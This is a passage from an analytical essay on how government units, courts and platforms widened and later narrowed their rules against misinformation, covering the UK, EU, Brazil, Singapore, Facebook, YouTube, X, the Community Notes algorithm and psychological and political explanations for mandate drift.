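According to the government's 2023 fact sheet, more than 95% of referrals since Russia's invasion of Ukraine concerned state-backed disinformation. In one example, Twitter removed a Russian embassy tweet claiming that actors had posed as victims of the attack on a maternity hospital in Mariupol. The figure suggests that the unit had by then returned to roughly its original target, but it doesn't cover the first two years of the pandemic.

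However, the government was wrong to deny in the fact sheet that the Rapid Response Unit had contact with social media companies. Big Brother Watch used a freedom of information response to show that it did. On 10 April 2020, a member of the unit asked Facebook to "urgently" delete a post by a courier who said he would be delivering Covid-19 tests to centres the next morning. This was one of at least six such contacts that month. Ministers had disclosed this power when they began to use it, three years before the denial. The government's press release of March 2020 announced that the response to false narratives could include working with platforms to remove content.

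### A new name, and the August 2024 riots

In October 2023 the government renamed the Counter Disinformation Unit the National Security Online Information Team, to reflect what Storey calls its national security remit. The unit's work was broader than its new name, since internal rules that Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024 kept public safety in the remit. The rules required ministers' agreement for sustained monitoring of a subject and barred staff from repeatedly targeting individuals. According to the group's summary, staff had to flag content that was harmful, broke a platform's terms or posed an emerging threat. If any one of those was enough, the test was looser than the one published in 2023, which required both a demonstrable risk and a breach of the terms.

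The team used the public safety part of its remit during the riots of August 2024. After a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport, false claims spread that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker, and crowds attacked hotels housing asylum seekers. On 3 and 4 August, the worst weekend of the violence, the team emailed TikTok. The emails became public a year later because the US House Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed TikTok for its messages about foreign speech laws. Cook's *Secretive Whitehall 'spy' unit used by Government to target social media posts* summarised The Telegraph's report on the emails.

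One post that officials raised showed a refused freedom of information request about the location of asylum hotels and referred to "undocumented fighting-age males". An official warned of significant risks that protests at the hotels would turn violent. Officials also mentioned "concerning narratives about the police and a 'two-tier' system", meaning the belief that police treated white protesters more harshly than others. They asked TikTok how it was dealing with such content but did not ask it to remove anything.

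Ministers could reasonably regard attacks on occupied hotels as a public safety emergency, and an official who sees a post that may draw a crowd to one has good reason to warn the platform. But ministers later told Parliament that the remit concerned false information. The refused request appears to have been genuine, and a claim that the police are biased is an opinion, even if unfair. Judging by the reported extracts, the posts were about a subject within the remit but were not the kind of speech it covered. The British government had refused for years to say how often it flagged posts, and the emails came out through a foreign legislature's subpoena, which revealed more than British requests for those figures had.

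### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the planned national centre

The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2026), addressed the unit in *Module 4 Report*, published in April. According to Starkey (2026), in *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'*, the inquiry found "in principle, nothing unlawful or inappropriate" about monitoring vaccine-related material online. Starkey also reports a conclusion that the unit's work was "lawful, necessary and proportionate". Storey had used the same words for what the unit's policy required of its staff, so they may describe the rule rather than a judgement on every entry in the reports. Molly Kingsley, who campaigned to keep schools open and whose tweet calling closures "unforgivable" reached the unit, called the statement "manifestly incorrect". The data protection regulator said it had found no evidence that the unit misused data.

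A body found to have acted lawfully may still have drifted from its mandate. For example, officials can lawfully read any public post, even for a purpose that nobody assigned them.

The arrangements changed again in summer 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the team's parent department. According to RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, he moved its work on information threats to the culture department. On 22 September he announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" attacks by hostile states. Martin (2026) reported in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that it could bring together work now spread across several departments. By mid-October the government had not decided the centre's scope or powers.

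The argument over that scope repeats the unit's history. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, recalls that the government promised that the army's 77th Brigade would look abroad, but that it then monitored domestic speech during the pandemic. Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, responded to such fears by saying that the government was "not interested in policing domestic political dissent". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, has the opposite worry. She welcomes the centre in *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026) but warns that it leaves domestic misinformation untouched.

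Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, supports the centre but would exclude all genuine speech and all domestic manipulation from its scope, with parliamentary scrutiny as a further check. Yet Pryce's list of proper targets includes individuals who manipulate the public "by amplifying extremist narratives in the UK". A foreign billionaire with a large following could fit that description while speaking openly and sincerely. A founding text would be much easier to enforce if it named covert conduct as the target and left out narratives.

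### The European Union: a list of articles and a code for platforms

In its March 2015 conclusions, the European Council, made up of the leaders of EU member states, called for a response to "Russia's ongoing disinformation campaigns". That sentence is the founding text of the East StratCom Task Force, a small team in the EU's diplomatic service. The team cannot force anyone to remove content. Its main product is EUvsDisinfo, a public database of what it considers pro-Kremlin disinformation.

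By early 2018 the database included articles from three Dutch outlets: the regional newspaper De Gelderlander and the websites GeenStijl and The Post Online. The outlets began legal action, then dropped the case after the task force withdrew the entries. That March the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking its government to press for EUvsDisinfo to close, but the EU kept it open.

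The team's work drifted from foreign campaigns to the domestic press, and its method helps explain why. Analysts looked for messages that resembled the Kremlin's, regardless of who had published them. The database carries a notice that a listing does not mean an outlet has links to the Kremlin or intended to deceive. But without intent to deceive, false content is misinformation rather than disinformation, and the notice does little to reassure a newspaper that finds itself on an official list. Defenders can fairly say that the error concerned a handful of entries among thousands and that the team corrected it, though it did so after the outlets had gone to lawyers.

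The EU's disinformation code widened differently, by gaining a role in regulation. Platforms and advertisers signed it as a voluntary promise in 2018, and a stronger version followed in 2022. Its commitments include cutting advertising income for disinformation, acting against fake accounts and giving researchers data. In February 2025 the European Commission and the board of national digital regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. Independent auditors now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed, and regulators can use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has dealt with serious risks to elections or public health.

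The Act provides for such codes, and the Commission announced the change, so the expansion was authorised. Critics object that the code is now voluntary in name only, because the Act's recitals let regulators take into account an unexplained refusal to join, and breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Practice up to 2025 was milder. X had left the code in 2023, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. The Commission fined X €120 million that December for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers, not for false posts. The Act also lets users contest removals.

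### Brazil: courts that investigated and regulated

On 14 March 2019, Dias Toffoli, then president of Brazil's Supreme Court, opened an inquiry into false news, threats and defamation aimed at the court, its judges and their families. No prosecutor had asked for it. Toffoli relied on an internal rule about crimes committed on the court's premises and chose a colleague, Alexandre de Moraes, to run it.

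A month later, as part of the inquiry into threats that Toffoli had opened, Moraes ordered the magazine Crusoé and the website O Antagonista to take down a story that linked Toffoli to a construction company's corruption case. The story was accurate and based on a genuine document, and Moraes lifted the order within days.

The full court upheld the inquiry in June 2020 by ten votes to one, but limited it. Prosecutors had to be able to follow it, and defence lawyers had to have access to the evidence. The judges confined it to real threats to the court's independence and excluded journalism and personal posts that were not part of a financed scheme of mass distribution. The ruling is unusually good evidence of the intended mandate, though it came 15 months after the inquiry began and from the court that the inquiry protected. The inquiry was still open in 2025.

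The electoral court acted just as quickly. On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off, it issued Resolution 23.714, which covered claims about the electoral process that were plainly untrue or "gravely decontextualised". The second category comes close to malinformation. Platforms that did not obey a removal order within two hours, or one hour around polling day, faced fines of at least 100,000 reais an hour. The court's president could extend an existing order to identical posts elsewhere without a new complaint. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the resolution.

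The case for these powers is stronger than the case for most emergency measures. President Jair Bolsonaro alleged for years, without evidence, that the voting machines were open to fraud. After he lost, his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace on 8 January 2023, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of attempting a coup. A false claim about the count can do damage before an ordinary lawsuit begins. Defenders add that the courts acted because prosecutors and Congress did not.

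That explains why somebody had to act, but it was still a problem that the judges were at once victims, investigators and the final authority on their own powers. The emergency rules also did not remain exceptional. In February 2024 the electoral court added wider duties for platforms and a ban on deepfakes to its general campaign regulations.

### Singapore: a wide law from the beginning

Singapore's parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act in May 2019, and it took effect that October. Any minister may issue a direction against a false statement of fact if the minister considers it in the public interest to do so. The Act defines a statement as false if it is false or misleading, "whether wholly or in part". Its definition of the public interest includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government.

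Ministers have mostly used correction directions, which leave the original post up but require its author to attach a notice giving the government's account. They can also order people to stop communicating a statement, and an individual who disobeys a direction risks a fine of S$20,000 and a year in prison. The first recipients, in late 2019, included the opposition politicians Brad Bowyer and Lim Tean, the Singapore Democratic Party, and a website editor based abroad who was critical of the government. Later directions dealt with Covid-19 rumours. In December 2024 ministers issued directions to Bloomberg and three other outlets over a report on sales of luxury houses.

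The government argues that a correction adds to debate, because readers can see both versions, and that opinion and satire fall outside the law. Critics answer that ministers are judging whether statements about their own work are true. In October 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the Act but said judges must decide for themselves whether a post makes the statement the minister attributes to it, and whether it is a false statement of fact. The court set aside part of a direction against the Singapore Democratic Party. But the person appealing bears the burden of proof and cannot use the Act's appeal procedure to argue that a direction was against the public interest.

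Little of this is drift, so the objection is to the mandate itself. Parliament chose a definition that covers misleading statements on any subject and by any speaker, and ministers have used the powers it gave them.

| Body or rule | Legal basis | Power to compel | Direction of widening | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British unit | Ministers' authority | None | Elections to Covid-19 and riots; falsehood to criticism | Ministers approved the subjects; no known decision covers criticism |
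| East StratCom | European Council conclusions | None | Russian campaigns to Dutch outlets | Nobody; the team withdrew the entries |
| EU code | Digital Services Act | Indirect, through audits and fines | Voluntary promise to regulatory benchmark | Commission and national regulators |
| Brazilian inquiry | Supreme Court's internal rules | Yes | Threats to journalism | Full court upheld the inquiry but excluded journalism |
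| Brazilian election rules | Electoral court resolution | Yes | Single posts to identical copies | Electoral court; Supreme Court let it stand |
| Singapore's Act | Statute | Yes | Little, because it began wide | Parliament |

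## How platform misinformation rules widened and were withdrawn

A platform's leaders can change its rules quickly, without approval from a parliament or court. A published change counts as an authorised expansion. For platforms, the drift test therefore depends mostly on whether a new rule still served the purpose the company gave for the old one, and whether moderators kept to the rule's wording.

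### Facebook: from imminent harm to a list of banned claims

Facebook already had a narrow rule against misinformation when the pandemic began. Since 2018 it had removed misinformation that could contribute to "imminent physical harm", such as rumours about the polio vaccine in Pakistan that put health workers at risk, according to its *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020). From January 2020 it applied the rule to false claims about Covid-19 cures, treatments, essential services and the severity of the outbreak, and it updated the list of claims on advice from bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO).

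Facebook's head of integrity wrote in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) that the company removed false claims such as that drinking bleach cures the virus and that physical distancing does not work. Acting on either claim could harm someone within days, so the rule was still close to its 2018 purpose.

Facebook left most other false claims up with a warning and showed them to fewer people. Independent fact-checkers rated a story, and software then found copies of it. In March 2020, about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts, or roughly 10,000 per article. Rosen reported that people who saw a warning did not view the post 95% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of what people believed, and Rosen did not say how often people open similar posts without a warning.

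The Japan Times (2020) reported that by August 2020 Facebook had removed more than 7 million posts, including a video in which President Trump said children were "almost immune" to Covid-19. Facebook still left up most false claims about the new vaccines until December, when it began removing those that public health experts had debunked.

The biggest expansion came on 8 February 2021. Facebook extended removal to false claims about "vaccines in general during the pandemic" and named four examples:

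- that Covid-19 is man-made or manufactured
- that vaccines do not prevent the diseases they target
- that catching the disease is safer than vaccination
- that vaccines are toxic, dangerous or cause autism

The claim about the virus's origin does not fit with the other three. A person who believes a laboratory made the virus can still keep their distance and get vaccinated, and Rosen did not explain how the belief would lead to physical harm. A possible defense, that people who suspect a cover-up will ignore health advice, would also justify removing almost any accusation against a health authority.

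The evidence was also unsettled. The day after Facebook's announcement, a WHO team visiting Wuhan called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", but within days the WHO's director-general said all hypotheses remained open. On 26 May Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin". The same day, President Biden announced that he had asked US intelligence agencies to report on the question within 90 days.

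The ban had lasted 107 days. Its wording did not cover every laboratory theory, because a natural virus that leaked from a laboratory would not be man-made. Rosen did not report in his updates how many posts moderators removed under this item or whether they observed that distinction. The reversal showed that Facebook had been removing one side of an open question under a rule meant for bleach and polio rumours, but it did not show that the theory was true. The expansion was authorised and public, but this part of it did not serve the original purpose.

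### YouTube: from Covid-19 to medicine in general

YouTube's Covid-19 rule, published in May 2020, banned claims that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. The company extended the rule to Covid-19 vaccines that October and to all approved vaccines in September 2021. In August 2023 it merged dozens of medical rules into three categories: prevention, treatment and denial (YouTube, 2023). It also began removing videos with false claims about cancer treatment, such as one telling viewers to "take vitamin C instead of radiation therapy".

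YouTube published its criteria for choosing subjects, though the move from an infectious disease to cancer looks like a large jump. A subject had to carry a high public health risk, be covered by public guidance from health authorities and attract misinformation. Cancer treatment arguably suited such a rule better than Covid-19 had, because doctors have studied radiation therapy for decades.

The rule on masks had a much weaker basis. According to NewsBusters, a site run by a conservative group that campaigns against such rules, YouTube had banned some claims that masks do not work, and changed that rule in August 2022. Health authorities had changed their advice on masks during 2020. Since YouTube treated a claim as false if it contradicted official advice, a video that was acceptable in March could have broken the rule by July.

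### Twitter's hacked-materials rule and the laptop story

In 2018, Twitter (renamed X in 2023) introduced a rule against using its service to distribute hacked material. Two years earlier, Russian intelligence officers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. The rule generally allowed news articles that discussed a hack.

On 14 October 2020 the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, whose father was then running for president. The newspaper said the material came from the owner of a computer repair shop. Twitter blocked users from posting links to the story or sending them in private messages, and locked the newspaper's account. Twitter cited its rule against hacked materials and also objected that images in the article showed private email addresses and phone numbers.

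Twitter's staff had reason to fear another foreign leak just before an election, and officials had warned platforms to expect one. But Twitter had no evidence that anyone had hacked this laptop. It used a rule against hackers to stop people from sharing a newspaper's report, without deciding whether the report was false. This was drift, because nobody had widened the written rule to cover journalism based on material of uncertain origin. The next day Twitter narrowed the rule to content shared by hackers or people working with them, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, then said blocking the link had been wrong. The newspaper's account stayed locked until 30 October.

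Facebook limited the story's spread for a few hours while it waited for fact-checkers. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would no longer demote posts that fact-checkers had not yet evaluated. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* criticises that concession because it gave hoaxes full reach before anyone had checked them. Waiting lets false stories spread during their busiest hours, but demoting posts before they are checked penalises true ones.

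### The rules narrow

Twitter stopped enforcing its Covid-19 misinformation rule on 23 November 2022, a month after Elon Musk bought the company. It disclosed the change in a line on its website, with much less publicity than it had given the rule. By its own count, it had suspended more than 11,000 accounts under the rule.

In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing videos that claimed fraud had changed the result of the 2020 US presidential election or an earlier one. It had removed tens of thousands of them since December 2020. YouTube said the removals could curb political speech without doing much to reduce violence or other harm. It kept its ban on misleading people about how to vote.

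Also in June 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended the worldwide application of its Covid-19 rules. Meta said in a statement quoted by Techyes that the emergency declaration "that triggered those rules has been lifted". This reason matched the purpose of the rules, but the decision came eight weeks after Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions, urged a reassessment.

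YouTube has since retired its last separate Covid-19 rules. In September 2025 its parent company told the House Judiciary Committee that creators banned from YouTube under Covid-19 and election rules no longer in force would have a chance to rejoin. In a pilot that October, YouTube let some banned creators apply for a new channel if they had lost their old one at least a year earlier. They did not get their subscribers back.

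Meta made the widest retreat. On 7 January 2025 it announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, and in April it stopped adding fact-check labels there. Meta said in a statement reproduced by Social Media Today that "Community Notes will start to appear". Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that a "false" rating reduced a post's distribution under the old programme, but a note does not.

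The companies did not withdraw all their misinformation rules. Meta's *Misinformation* policy still lists false claims that the company removes, and three of the four examples from February 2021 remain in some form. The main exception allows users to say that Covid-19, flu and malaria vaccines do not stop people from catching the disease. The vaccine rules that Facebook announced for the pandemic have therefore remained in place after it. Meta's *Vaccine Discouragement* rule is stricter and bans any advertisement that discourages vaccination.

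YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* keeps the prevention and treatment categories but no longer lists denial. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Platform | What it still removes | What it does about other false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Listed vaccine claims, dangerous cures, false voting information, and claims likely to lead to imminent harm | Notes in the United States; fact-check labels in many other countries |
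| YouTube | Claims that contradict health authorities on preventing or treating specific conditions; false voting information | Information panels and age limits on some videos |
| X | False voting information, under a rule rewritten in 2023; no Covid-19 rule | Community Notes |

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes began at Twitter in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers called contributors add context to posts, and other contributors decide which notes the public sees:

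1. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
3. An algorithm compares those ratings with how the same people have rated other notes.
4. If the note scores high enough among people who usually disagree, X shows it beneath the post to everyone.
5. Rating continues, so a note can disappear again. Its status becomes permanent two weeks after its author wrote it.

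The requirement for agreement exists because contributors tend to write notes on their political opponents' posts. Under a simple majority vote, the larger or more active side could publish any note it liked on the other side's posts.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula at the centre of the system. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

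Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i<sub>u</sub>* is this rater's generosity. The algorithm also infers a viewpoint for each rater, *f<sub>u</sub>*, and each note, *f<sub>n</sub>*, from patterns of agreement, without anyone labelling a person as left or right. If the two viewpoints match, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, *i<sub>n</sub>*, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. A note generally needs an *i<sub>n</sub>* of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several further checks.

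Suppose a note corrects a false post about the Elm Street polling station. If only one side rates it helpful, the algorithm attributes the split to viewpoint, so *i<sub>n</sub>* stays low and the note stays hidden, even if most raters liked it. If both sides rate it helpful, viewpoint cannot explain the ratings, so *i<sub>n</sub>* rises.

A note's score also depends on how many ratings it receives. Laprevotte calculates that the algorithm in effect starts each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's real ratings average 0.8 above what generosity and viewpoint predict, it needs nine of them to reach the threshold. If they average 0.5 above, it needs 36. This protects against a handful of friends pushing a note through, but many good notes never attract enough raters. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every main check except the helpfulness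 score, and found that a third would reach the threshold with more ratings of the same quality.

### Speed, coverage and effect

The requirement for agreement seems to produce accurate notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of notes about Covid-19 vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. But according to Laprevotte, X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

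That delay explains why measured effects can look both large and small. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023, of which 6,757 received a published note. They compared each of these with posts whose proposed notes were never published, matched on how they had spread beforehand. After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than in the comparison and views were 13.5% lower. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because most of the spread happened before the note appeared.

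Other results on the effects of notes are mixed. X's own tests during the pilot found that people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post, but an analysis after the full launch found no significant fall in engagement, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 corrected posts with a similar number whose notes never appeared, and found no detectable difference in what the users posted later.

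Published notes can also disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that, in data from 2022 to 2024, 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Notes received many new ratings after they were published, and people whose views differed from the note writer's increasingly rated them unhelpful. Notes on health, politics and influential accounts were more likely to disappear, so the system was less stable on subjects that the old misinformation rules had covered.

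X has tried to increase the supply of notes with AI. Since September 2025, outside developers' programs have been able to propose notes, and the number published daily has risen by 86%. Miller and colleagues report that X's own AI writer produced 52% of published notes in June 2026. Human contributors still decide which notes appear. X gives AI writers a larger daily quota if more of their notes are approved. This rule saves raters' time, but it also rewards AI writers for choosing posts on which people are likely to agree.

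Renée DiResta, who worked on the Election Integrity Partnership at Stanford, built one of these AI writers for the 2026 midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a viral claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and state officials disputed the claim. Both humans and AI programs proposed notes on it, but none won enough agreement to appear.

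Her example is consistent with a wider count by NewsGuard, which found no note on 93.1% of the false midterm claims it examined on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard chose the claims, so the figure measures how often notes appeared on claims that one company considered important and false.

Meta's notes cover even less of what professional fact-checkers choose to check. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked at posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 and found notes on 3.0% of those on Instagram, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under fact-checking. Both statements can be true if contributors choose different subjects from fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community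 Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, similarly concluded that amateur note-writers behaved differently from professional fact-checkers during the midterms.

Mündges notes that Meta published about 50,000 notes in the United States in the program's first year and a half, while fact-check labels in the EU covered more than 49 million pieces of content in 2025 alone. Most of the gap probably arises because software can apply one fact-check to thousands of duplicates, while each copy of a post needs its own note and ratings. The figures therefore show how many more copies carried a correction, but not that fact-checkers examined a thousand times as many claims.

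Meta wants to extend Community Notes anyway. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, without showing them to the public, and said it hoped they would replace fact-checking there, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The test includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, although the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* had advised against starting in repressive states or countries in crisis. In Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, fact-checkers complained that both countries were included.

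### Did the rules go too far, or did the retreat?

Critics say the rules went further than the evidence justified and suppressed legitimate dispute. Their best example is the ban on laboratory-origin claims, because the question was open and the link to physical harm was weak. The laptop decision also supports their case, although it concerned hacking rather than falsehood. They can also question what removal achieved. In a 2023 study of Facebook's vaccine rules in *Science Advances*, Broniatowski and colleagues found that the company removed some anti-vaccine content, and some pro-vaccine content as well, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall.

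But the critics' examples come from a small part of the rules. The rules also covered the claims that bleach cures Covid-19 and that vaccines cause autism, which were false in 2021 and still are. The record supports criticism of particular items, and of adding them to a list whose stated purpose they did not serve, but it does not show that most of the list was wrong.

Defenders answer that companies facing a new disease had no better guide than health authorities, and that Facebook corrected its mistake about the virus's origin within four months. This is a fair argument for acting quickly but a weaker one for deferring to those authorities permanently, because official advice can change for reasons other than evidence. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. YouTube's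 policy bans contradicting health authorities and separately lists the claim that a vaccine causes autism as an example of banned content, so in the United States the two parts of the policy now conflict.

The defenders also argue that withdrawal left harm unaddressed. They have good evidence about coverage but much less about harm itself. The studies of notes count reposts, views and missing corrections, but none measures extra infections or lost votes. The gap in coverage also existed before Meta's retreat and extends beyond the United States. The Oversight Board (2026) examined an AI-generated conflict video with more than 700,000 views on Facebook. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its fact-checkers reviewed it. Meta later said the video did not break its misinformation rule because it did not directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

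## Finding the causes of expansion

Government units, courts and platforms in several countries widened their work against false information within a few years of one another. At least five mechanisms could have caused this, and each would produce a different pattern of when and where mandates widen.

### Five possible causes

Loosely defined terms let staff apply a mandate to new material without changing its wording. The person who decides whether a new rumour fits a phrase such as "critical infrastructure" may not need anyone's approval.

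Crises give officials a good reason to take on new powers before they have debated the limits. Ending those powers afterwards takes another decision, which few people treat as urgent.

Staff and tools can also outlast the threat that justified them. A team that has finished its election work still has paid staff, software and contacts at platforms, and its manager gains little by giving up the budget.

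Blame often falls harder on missed harms than on wrongful restrictions. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a probability *p* that a post is harmful, and missing a harmful post costs λ times as much as restricting a harmless one. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *p*λ, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The moderator does better to restrict whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

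If restricting a harmless post is as bad as missing a harmful one, the moderator restricts posts that are more likely than not to be harmful. If missing a harmful post is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to a 9% chance of harm, even though the definition of harm hasn't changed.

An agency's outside partners may not be subject to the same auditors, legal limits and information requests as the agency. *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, an essay on American government, lists private control over a public bureaucracy as one of the undesirable ways that power can collect in bureaucracies.

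| Cause | Prediction | Case to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic definitions | Vague categories grow more than precise ones | CISA's move from election systems towards "cognitive infrastructure" |
| Crises | Scope widens in an emergency and stays wide afterwards | The temporary British cell that became permanent in 2020 |
| Idle staff and tools | New work begins as the old work runs down, with the same people | The Virality Project, which began weeks after the 2020 election |
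| Uneven blame | Restrictions increase after a publicised miss and decrease when wrongful restrictions become costly | Twitter's block on the laptop story, four years after the Russian leaks |
| Outside partners | The widest practice appears at the partner | Logically's report on Carlo's tweet about vaccine passports |

These causes can work together. The pandemic gave the British unit a reason to expand, and a loosely worded letter from Downing Street left it room to do so.

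### How a category widens when examples become rare

A team may also widen its work without noticing. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found that people expand a category when clear examples of it become rare (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018).

In their basic experiment, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots one at a time and decided whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students that share then fell in steps, reaching 6% from the 351st dot onwards, while for the others it stayed at half. The students who saw fewer blue dots began to call colours blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students' judgements barely changed.

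In another version, the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, but the students still widened the category. In a further experiment with 91 students, the researchers asked some to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and told others as well that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. The statistical measure of the gap between students who saw blue dots become rarer and those who saw a steady share was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the prize. The prize therefore weakened the effect without removing it, and the instruction alone did not help.

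The effect was the same when blue dots suddenly became rare. When they increased from 6% to 50% of the dots, the effect reversed, and people called fewer borderline dots blue.

Levari and colleagues then tested judgements more like those made in moderation. They showed 48 people 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each face was threatening. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Another 84 people played members of a research ethics committee and judged 240 short proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

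The ethics experiment most resembles a moderator's job, because participants read text and applied a contestable standard. But the participants were students working alone in a single session, without a detailed rulebook or appeals.

### Replications and limits

The colour result has held up well. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced it. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) also reproduced it, in an analysis of 51 people, but the effect reversed when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. They then called fewer dots blue as blue dots became rare. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes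 are false alarms.

Results for more complex judgements are weaker. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, neither group changed its standard significantly without feedback, and both became more cautious with feedback. The fall was much smaller than in Levari's experiments, so the result is only modest evidence against the effect. Their review of face-matching studies describes one that found a widening, one that found a small widening and one that found no significant change.

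Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats published psychology experiments, failed in 2024 to reproduce a related finding about how young women judge body size. Its replication had 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original. The group thinks the design probably explains the failure, because participants saw very few of the borderline images where the effect was most likely to appear.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a later experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also gained more extreme examples, so that borderline items kept their relative position. This suggests that the effect occurs because people judge an item partly by where it falls among the others they have seen.

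For counter-misinformation teams, this could explain a gradual move from clear falsehoods to exaggeration and then to opinion. It does not explain why a team would take up a new subject or start flagging posts it used to rebut. It also fits badly with the expansions of 2020, when false claims about Covid-19 were multiplying, because Levari's reversed experiment suggests that people narrow a category when clear examples become more common. The effect is a more likely cause of expansion in a quiet year, when analysts have targets to meet and few obvious cases. A researcher could test this by giving a team the same borderline posts in a busy month and a quiet one.

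Feedback might protect a real team, but it usually arrives late and covers only some decisions. When a platform rejects a flag, the sender learns that it may have been a false alarm. But an analyst will rarely hear that an entry in an internal report was a mistake, because few people will see the entry.

### Bureaucratic drift

Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency moves policy away from what its legislature enacted. Political scientists start from disagreement between the two, rather than error, to explain it. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) treats drift as a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another that has its own preferences and is hard to watch.

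A legislature may fail to correct an agency even after it finds out that the agency has exceeded its mandate. Suppose a scale measures a unit's coverage, where 0 means only foreign governments' false claims about voting and 10 means any misleading statement by anyone. One chamber of the legislature prefers 2, the other prefers 5 and the president prefers 7. They compromise on 4. The unit's staff prefer 6 and quietly work at that level. The first chamber wants to restore the limit of 4, but the president prefers 6 to 4 and vetoes the bill. Unless the legislature can override the veto, the staff can choose any point from 2 to 7 without facing a new law, because any change from a point in that range would make either the first chamber or the president worse off.

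Legislators can control an agency in two main ways. They can monitor it and reward or punish it afterwards, which takes time and staff, or they can set procedures in advance. For example, a duty to publish a proposed change lets opponents object before the agency has settled into a new practice. McNollgast's *The Political Economy of Law* reviews the research that grew out of this approach, much of which uses game theory to work out how each side anticipates the other's moves.

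Procedures do not always give politicians more control, however. In a study in *Regulation & Governance*, Woods surveyed state administrators and found that they perceived less influence from elected officials where rules had to pass tests such as cost-benefit analysis. The survey measured only perceptions, but it is a reason not to assume that more procedural requirements give a legislature more control over an agency.

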